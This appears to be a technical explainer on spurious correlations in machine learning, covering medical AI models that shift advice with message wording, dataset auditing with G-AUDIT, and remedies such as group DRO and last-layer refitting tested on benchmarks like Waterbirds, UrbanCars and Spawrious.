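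Slides also differ between hospitals. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, describes generalisation to new hospitals as the central barrier for models of this kind. It lists differences in staining, scanners and tissue processing, among others. Laboratories also use different tests for BRAF mutations, so the labels can vary too. Testing a model at another hospital would help detect reliance on staining or scanners. It would probably not detect reliance on MSI, because BRAF mutations and MSI are likely to occur together there as well, so the subgroup test is still needed.

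The university says the models can still be useful for research and for deciding which patients to test first, but they should not replace molecular tests.

### Patients' messages with the same clinical facts

Evaluations of medical language models mostly use exam questions, which differ considerably from what patients and doctors write. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy was 71% on exam questions but 28% on real patient records, though the records may simply be harder. Exam scores can also depend on the format of the test, such as the order of the answer options in multiple-choice questions.

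In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary written by GPT-4 and a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's sex matters. The nine changes included swapping or removing gender, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and making the tone uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really").

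Four models were tested on the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. For each message, they had to predict whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or referral. This table covers the question about managing at home and gives differences from the results on the original messages, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

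| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Typing errors made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it in one direction, since the 1.0-point shift towards less care is within the margin of error. A colourful tone raised errors that gave the patient too little care by 5.9 points, judged against clinicians' answers. The effects were smaller for the other two questions. For example, a colourful tone changed the advice about a visit by 5.4 points. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

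The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for spaces and exclamation marks. A program made the mechanical changes, but Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to change their tone or gender and may have altered some of the facts. Uncertain wording can also change a message's medical meaning. A patient who writes "I think I maybe had some chest pain" describes a less definite symptom than one who writes "I had chest pain", and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. Extra spaces don't change the meaning, so the 6.4-point change is more clearly a fault, even though it is smaller.

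Nobody has shown which correlation, if any, causes these changes. Dramatic or careless messages may have described milder complaints in the models' training data, but the models could also be unstable when the wording is unfamiliar. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

### People given the same altered messages

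The MedPerturb dataset adds a comparison with people. It contains 800 versions of clinical cases, and 36 medical students answered the same three questions about them as the models. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to changes of gender and tone. They measured consistency by mutual information, which indicates how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. If $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ to the original version and $b$ to the altered one, it is

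$$\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Mutual information can understate consistency when one answer is very common. In an invented example, a model says "yes" to 2% of cases and never changes its answers, but its mutual information is only 0.10 because its answers are so predictable. A group of people who say "yes" to 40% of cases and change 15% of their answers would score 0.25, even though they are less consistent.

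The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, which could explain at least part of their lower score. However, no student saw two versions of the same case, so the human results include disagreements between students, which should make people look less consistent than they are. Mutual information alone therefore doesn't show whether the finding is right.

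The students' recommendations changed more than the models' when GPT-4 rewrote a case as a conversation or a summary of one. For these versions, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the new formats may hide or play down some clinical information. If so, the students may have responded sensibly to a change in the facts, and the smaller change in the models' answers could be the bigger problem.

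### Auditing data before training

Developers could avoid some of these errors by looking for risky cues before they train a model. G-AUDIT, a method developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks the recorded attributes of a dataset, such as a patient's age or an image's size. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, give each attribute two scores:

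- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the right answer. It is the mutual information between the two, adjusted for chance.
- Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. To measure it, a small network learns to predict the attribute from the images or text, and the score is the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

A cue is risky only if it is both easy to detect and useful for predicting the diagnosis. The metal token in a chest X-ray is easy to detect, but it would be harmless if every hospital had the same rate of pneumonia. The method needs no diagnostic model, though it trains small networks to measure detectability.

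To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks on the cancerous and the harmless cases. If skin cancer is more common in older patients, a network trained on both could partly predict a patient's age by recognising cancer. Within each group, every patient has the same diagnosis, so the network cannot use it to predict age.

They tried G-AUDIT on 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, where the task is to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones.

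| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size were the riskiest attributes, probably because they reflect the camera or the clinic. Both remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions.

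Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much performance a model could lose from a utility as small as 0.05. They added an artificial mark to the pictures, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model each time. They then tested each model with the mark always indicating the wrong diagnosis. For a mark about as useful as the year or the image size, AUC fell by around 0.2. If both diagnoses were equally common, a mark that matched the diagnosis in about 63% of pictures would have a utility of 0.05. The link between mark and diagnosis is therefore weak in training and completely reversed in testing. Real changes of camera or clinic will rarely cause such a reversal, and the researchers present the result as a worst case.

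*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of G-AUDIT for images, reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts in tests involving hundreds of trained models. G-AUDIT extends the approach to text and tables. In medical records containing language that might stigmatise patients, clinical specialty was more informative about the correct label than race or sex on two of three tasks, and a check limited to patients' demographics would have missed it.

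### What an audit can miss

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* explains the purpose of G-AUDIT with the example of a dataset that combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. A model can learn to associate rulers and image quality with cancer, and then misjudge a patient's smartphone photograph, which has no ruler. The article also describes a model that gave 40% more false positives when a clinician had drawn on the skin.

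However, the table does not include the ruler. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, so it would find the ruler directly only if the dataset noted which pictures contained one. It might still flag image size if the two clinics' cameras produced pictures of different sizes, but a developer who responded by standardising the cameras would leave the rulers in place. The same need for records applies to the chest tubes and watermarks that Drenkow and colleagues say their method could have detected automatically.

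G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two attributes that predict the diagnosis only in combination. Low detectability may mean that the small network missed a cue that a larger one would use. An attribute with zero utility can still affect accuracy. Skin colour did not help predict the diagnosis in this dataset, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if the training data included few examples of it.

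### When the hospital is legitimate evidence

Drenkow and colleagues say that people with medical knowledge must decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a flaw in the dataset or reasonable for a model to use. For example, age raises the risk of many cancers, so using it may be appropriate.

Even the hospital where an X-ray was taken can be good evidence of whether a patient has pneumonia. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with this shadow has a 61% chance of pneumonia. At NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is 3.5%. A doctor or model that ignored this difference would make worse decisions.

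This works only if the difference in rates is real. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a high rate of pneumonia was plausible. But Zech and colleagues also labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays more liberally, counting pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. Part of the difference therefore comes from how the researchers read the reports, and using that part would not help a doctor.

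The rate must also apply where the model is used. Another hospital may use the same brand of scanner as Mount Sinai but have different patients. A model that infers the rate from how the image looks would then wrongly raise its estimates, and the error would be hard to correct. If the local rate were entered separately, the hospital could update it, and doctors would know that the estimate already includes it, so they wouldn't adjust for it again.

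Whether a cue is legitimate or misleading depends on the model's purpose. Drenkow and colleagues also audited intensive-care records used to predict whether a patient will die, and found that ventilator use was highly detectable. Ventilator use is a sign of severe illness, so it is reasonable evidence for forecasting how many patients will survive. It is much less useful for identifying patients who are about to need a ventilator, because doctors have already made that decision for everyone on one.

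## Retraining a model to ignore a misleading cue

Developers can try to train a model to ignore a cue that is clearly misleading for the task. Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest.

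| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

These shares explain how ordinary training could reach 97.3% average accuracy with only 60.0% in the worst group. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, its errors lowered the average by less than half a point. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land could still average 98.8%.

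The test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so the rare groups have enough pictures for a reliable score. To get the 97.3% average, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the accuracy on each of the four groups by that group's share of the training set. The network therefore classified less than 97.3% of the test pictures correctly.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the aim is

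$$ \min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where the group weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. This is the same as minimising the worst-group loss, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Writing the aim this way leads to a training loop:

1. Start with some weight on each group, for instance a quarter each.
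2. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on that example and $\eta$ is a small step size. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose that the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on the other three groups, and that $\eta$ is 0.1. In each round, when every group has one turn, the weight on waterbirds on land grows by a factor of $e^{0.18}\approx 1.2$ relative to the others. If the losses stay the same, that weight rises from 25% to 67% after ten rounds. As the network improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight stops growing.

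On its own, this did not work well. Once a network has memorised its training set, its loss is close to zero in every group and the loop has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training after one pass through the data. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

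| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions that helped group DRO greatly harmed ordinary training. A network that cannot fit every picture gets some wrong, and the average loss rises least if those are the 56 waterbirds on land.

Models also tend to do worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.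 Their best version reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy.

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same fixed weight. This came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, at 88.0%. On MultiNLI (called MNLI in the discussion of reading tests), where negation words are the misleading cue, it scored 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Some groups are harder to learn than others, so equal weights are not always best. On MultiNLI, they gave the rarest group too much weight, and accuracy in other groups fell.

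Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the labels can be imperfect. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary because the network has already learned the core feature. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test pictures and on pictures of the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

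| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background still recognised birds on plain grey about as well as the other networks did. It could identify the bird, but gave too much weight to the background when the image had one.

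These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the relevant features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, using pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit stacked on top of a photograph. When the digit always matched the label during training, the networks scored 0% on pictures with a misleading digit. Yet in two of three datasets, a simple classifier could still identify the lower half of the picture from the network's internal features. In the third, which had photographs of cars and trucks, it could do this well only if the digit had been wrong in at least 1% of the training pictures.

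Their remedy, called deep feature reweighting, keeps those features and changes only how the network combines them. For two classes, the last layer calculates

$$P(\text{waterbird}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features from the earlier layers. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Freeze the earlier layers, so that $\phi$ no longer changes, and discard $w$ and $b$.
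3. Build a small balanced set from separate data, keeping every example of the smallest group and equally many random examples of each other group.
4. Fit a new $w$ and $b$ to this set, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced set, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, so giving it weight doesn't help the model. Each cell of this table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and comments are grouped by whether they mention, for example, women or Muslims.

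| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

These results, from ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text, were among the best of their time. Both remedies lowered average accuracy, as did training on random backgrounds and fine-tuning on SpuriVerse. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the average weights each group by its share of the training data, because the cue helps prediction on data with those proportions.

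Refitting the last layer requires group labels only for the small balanced set. On Waterbirds, however, that set comes from the validation data, which the dataset's creators had balanced between backgrounds. If waterbirds are about as common in the validation data as in the training set, the validation data contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with the 56 available to group DRO. A developer who sets aside a random part of a skewed dataset would have far fewer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting on the training data worked significantly worse.

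Refitting the last layer cannot add features that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network's last layer on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains the ImageNet photographs redrawn as paintings. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on those images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

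Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the shape bias of the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It was only 20.5%, no higher than for an ordinary ResNet-50, even though this network had detected objects best. They suggest that its earlier layers had learned more about shape while its last layer still favoured texture. If so, shape bias is a poor measure of what a network's features contain.

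### Two misleading cues at once

Waterbirds has a single, known misleading cue. To study a harder case, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, which has two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background with another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

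A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on this mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15 points when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were. The log-odds used for cows and camels may explain why the last loss is much larger than the other two combined. Each cue has a weight of 2.94. If the cues disagree, they cancel, and the prediction depends on the car itself. If both are misleading, their combined weight is 5.89, or odds of about 360 to 1, and few cars provide such strong evidence of their type.

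Li and colleagues then tested the remedies with labels for one cue or for both. The accuracies below are calculated from the losses they report, and the last column is calculated from the others, with equal weight for each of the four combinations of cues.

| Method and labels | Training mixture | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74% |
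| Group DRO, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 75% |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74% |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84% |
| Last layer, background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% | 77% |
| Last layer, object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% | 75% |
| Last layer, both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% | 74% |

With labels for only the background, group DRO reduced the accuracy loss caused by a misleading background from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss caused by a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because Li and colleagues chose when to stop training separately for each set of labels.) Labels for only the object had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, a game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

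This happens because, when the groups depend only on the car and the background, the nearby object still matches the car in 95% of the pictures in every group. A network can therefore do better on urban cars in the countryside by relying more on the fire hydrant. The last column shows that group DRO with one set of labels mostly shifted errors to other pictures instead of reducing them. Refitting the last layer increased reliance on the unlabelled cue by less, but it also removed less of the reliance on the labelled one.

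Using labels for both cues solved more of the problem, but some groups are so rare that a fully balanced selection would keep only about 1% of the training pictures. A network trained on such a selection scored only 71.1% on the training mixture.

Other methods try to infer group labels from a network's early mistakes instead of requiring them in advance. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The result depends on when the first network stops training. After one pass through UrbanCars, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. So JTT with one pass reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object, while JTT with two passes did the reverse.

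Li and colleagues propose a method that requires knowing which cues mislead but not which pictures contain them. They change one cue at a time, for instance by swapping backgrounds between classes, and train a separate last layer for each kind of change. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues mislead to 5.9 points. However, the test closely resembles the training, because both draw replacement cues from the same small collection.

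Ordinary photographs provide weaker evidence than UrbanCars that suppressing one cue can strengthen another. Training a ResNet-50's last layer on restyled pictures increased the advantage that a watermark gave it on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the test had only 50 photographs of cartons, so the increase amounts to three photographs.

### Training against noise

Some training methods meant to make a network more robust, such as adversarial training, also increase its reliance on a misleading cue. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training does this because it favours small weights, which rewards a model for using a spurious feature alongside the core one.

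The size of a background gives it a further advantage. Suppose that a bird's colouring differs between two species by 0.1 in brightness over 100 pixels, and that the backgrounds differ by the same amount over 2,500 pixels. The total length of each difference is

$$0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times\sqrt{2500}=5.$$

Noise with a length of 1 can erase all of the difference between the birds but only a fifth of the difference between the backgrounds. The background is therefore the more dependable cue under this kind of attack, and training on attacked pictures rewards the network for using it. The numbers are invented, but photographs often have more background than animal.

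The strong penalty in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment also favours small weights, so it could have harmed ordinary training partly by spreading weight onto the background. Nobody tested this on Waterbirds.

### Whether the gains carry over

A remedy tuned on Waterbirds may not work on other data. *Spawrious* is a harder test, with 152,064 artificial images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. An image generator made the images from short descriptions, and a captioning model helped discard those without a dog. In the simpler version, each breed appears against its own typical background in 97% of the images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. Every test image shows a breed against a different background, usually one typical of another breed.

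In the other version, pairs of breeds share pairs of places. On its hard setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test swaps the places. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet:

| Method | One place per breed, hard | Shared places, medium | Shared places, hard | Average of six tests |
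|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 53.1% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar averages and spreads in both halves of the training data. No method reached 70% accuracy on the hard setting with shared places, although all scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the usual backgrounds.

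In *Spawrious*, group DRO gained only two points on average over ordinary training, compared with about 30 in the worst group of Waterbirds. When breeds share places, no training picture shows a bulldog on a mountain, so reweighting the training pictures cannot make that combination count for more. The researchers also tuned every method on data with the usual backgrounds, whereas researchers using Waterbirds normally tune for accuracy in the worst group. *Spawrious* did not test refitting the last layer, which would have needed some pictures of the missing combinations.

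The ranking of the methods also depended on the network. With a small ResNet-18, MMD-AAE, which also tries to make features similar across the training data, averaged 71.9%, the best of six methods. With the larger ResNet-50, it scored 70.2%, the same as ordinary training.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels at all, so those that normally balance groups could balance only the classes. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for refitting the last layer.

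Refitting gained 11 to 34 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays, but its results on the other eight datasets were slightly lower overall than with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, group DRO (64.1%) and refitting (63.8%) both did worse than ordinary training (66.4%). The large gain from group DRO on this text dataset therefore seems to depend on having labels for negation.

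Refitting still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, probably because the validation set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. On CelebA, whose makers did not balance the validation set this way, refitting reached 73.7% without group labels and 88.3% with them.

To find out when such methods help, Yang and colleagues separated four kinds of shift and measured the effect of training the last layer on balanced data:

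| Kind of shift | Change in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A cue accompanies the label in training but not in the test | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare in training | +11.9 |
| Some attributes, such as a type of background, are rare in training | 0.0 |
| Some attributes are missing from training | −0.4 |

When attributes were rare, balancing the data for the earlier layers helped by only 1.1 points. Ordinary training thus seems to produce good enough features for some shifts but not all. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved results for the worst-performing group.

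Stopping training at the point of highest overall accuracy lowered accuracy on the worst group by an average of 15.0 points across six datasets, compared with the best possible stopping point. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no group labels.

Improving worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, a model that flags more X-rays as abnormal will miss fewer sick patients in the group it handles worst, but more of the X-rays it flags will be normal.

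### Why benchmarks rank the methods differently

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) starts by comparing those published results across datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds did only somewhat better than others on CelebA, and they tended to do worse on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 classes in six kinds of setting. Bell and colleagues report that refitting the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

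That example is weaker evidence than it seems. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, refitting scored highest on NICO++, at 38.0%, so its rank depends on the information the methods are given. Its lead over ordinary training (35.0%) was also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in every run, and another scored exactly 25.0%. Such simple fractions suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test pictures, in which case one or two of them could change the ranking.

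The disagreement could also be legitimate, because the datasets do not all measure the same thing. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar problem should rank the remedies similarly. To measure how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they compare two models on its worst group:

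$$K=\ln\frac{P(\text{right labels}\mid\text{model trained with equal weight on each group})}{P(\text{right labels}\mid\text{model trained in the ordinary way})}.$$

A large $K$ means that removing the incentive to use the cue makes the right labels much more probable. A value near zero means that removing the incentive makes little difference, either because the group is hard for some other reason or because the model never relied on the cue. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, which also had a $K$ of 1.32.

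The original photographs of ImageNet-9 failed all three requirements. Accuracy hardly differed between groups, and the remedies scored about the same. Both results fit the earlier estimate that misleading backgrounds caused errors on only about 3% of those photographs. MultiNLI met the first two requirements but not the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks was unrelated to how similar their values of $K$ were.

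Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate $K$ for their own data and choose the remedy that does best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This is more sensible than averaging over benchmarks that measure different things, but calculating $K$ requires knowing the groups. A developer who has not noticed the fire hydrants in UrbanCars would calculate $K$ for the background alone, and could choose a remedy that makes the model rely more on the hydrants.
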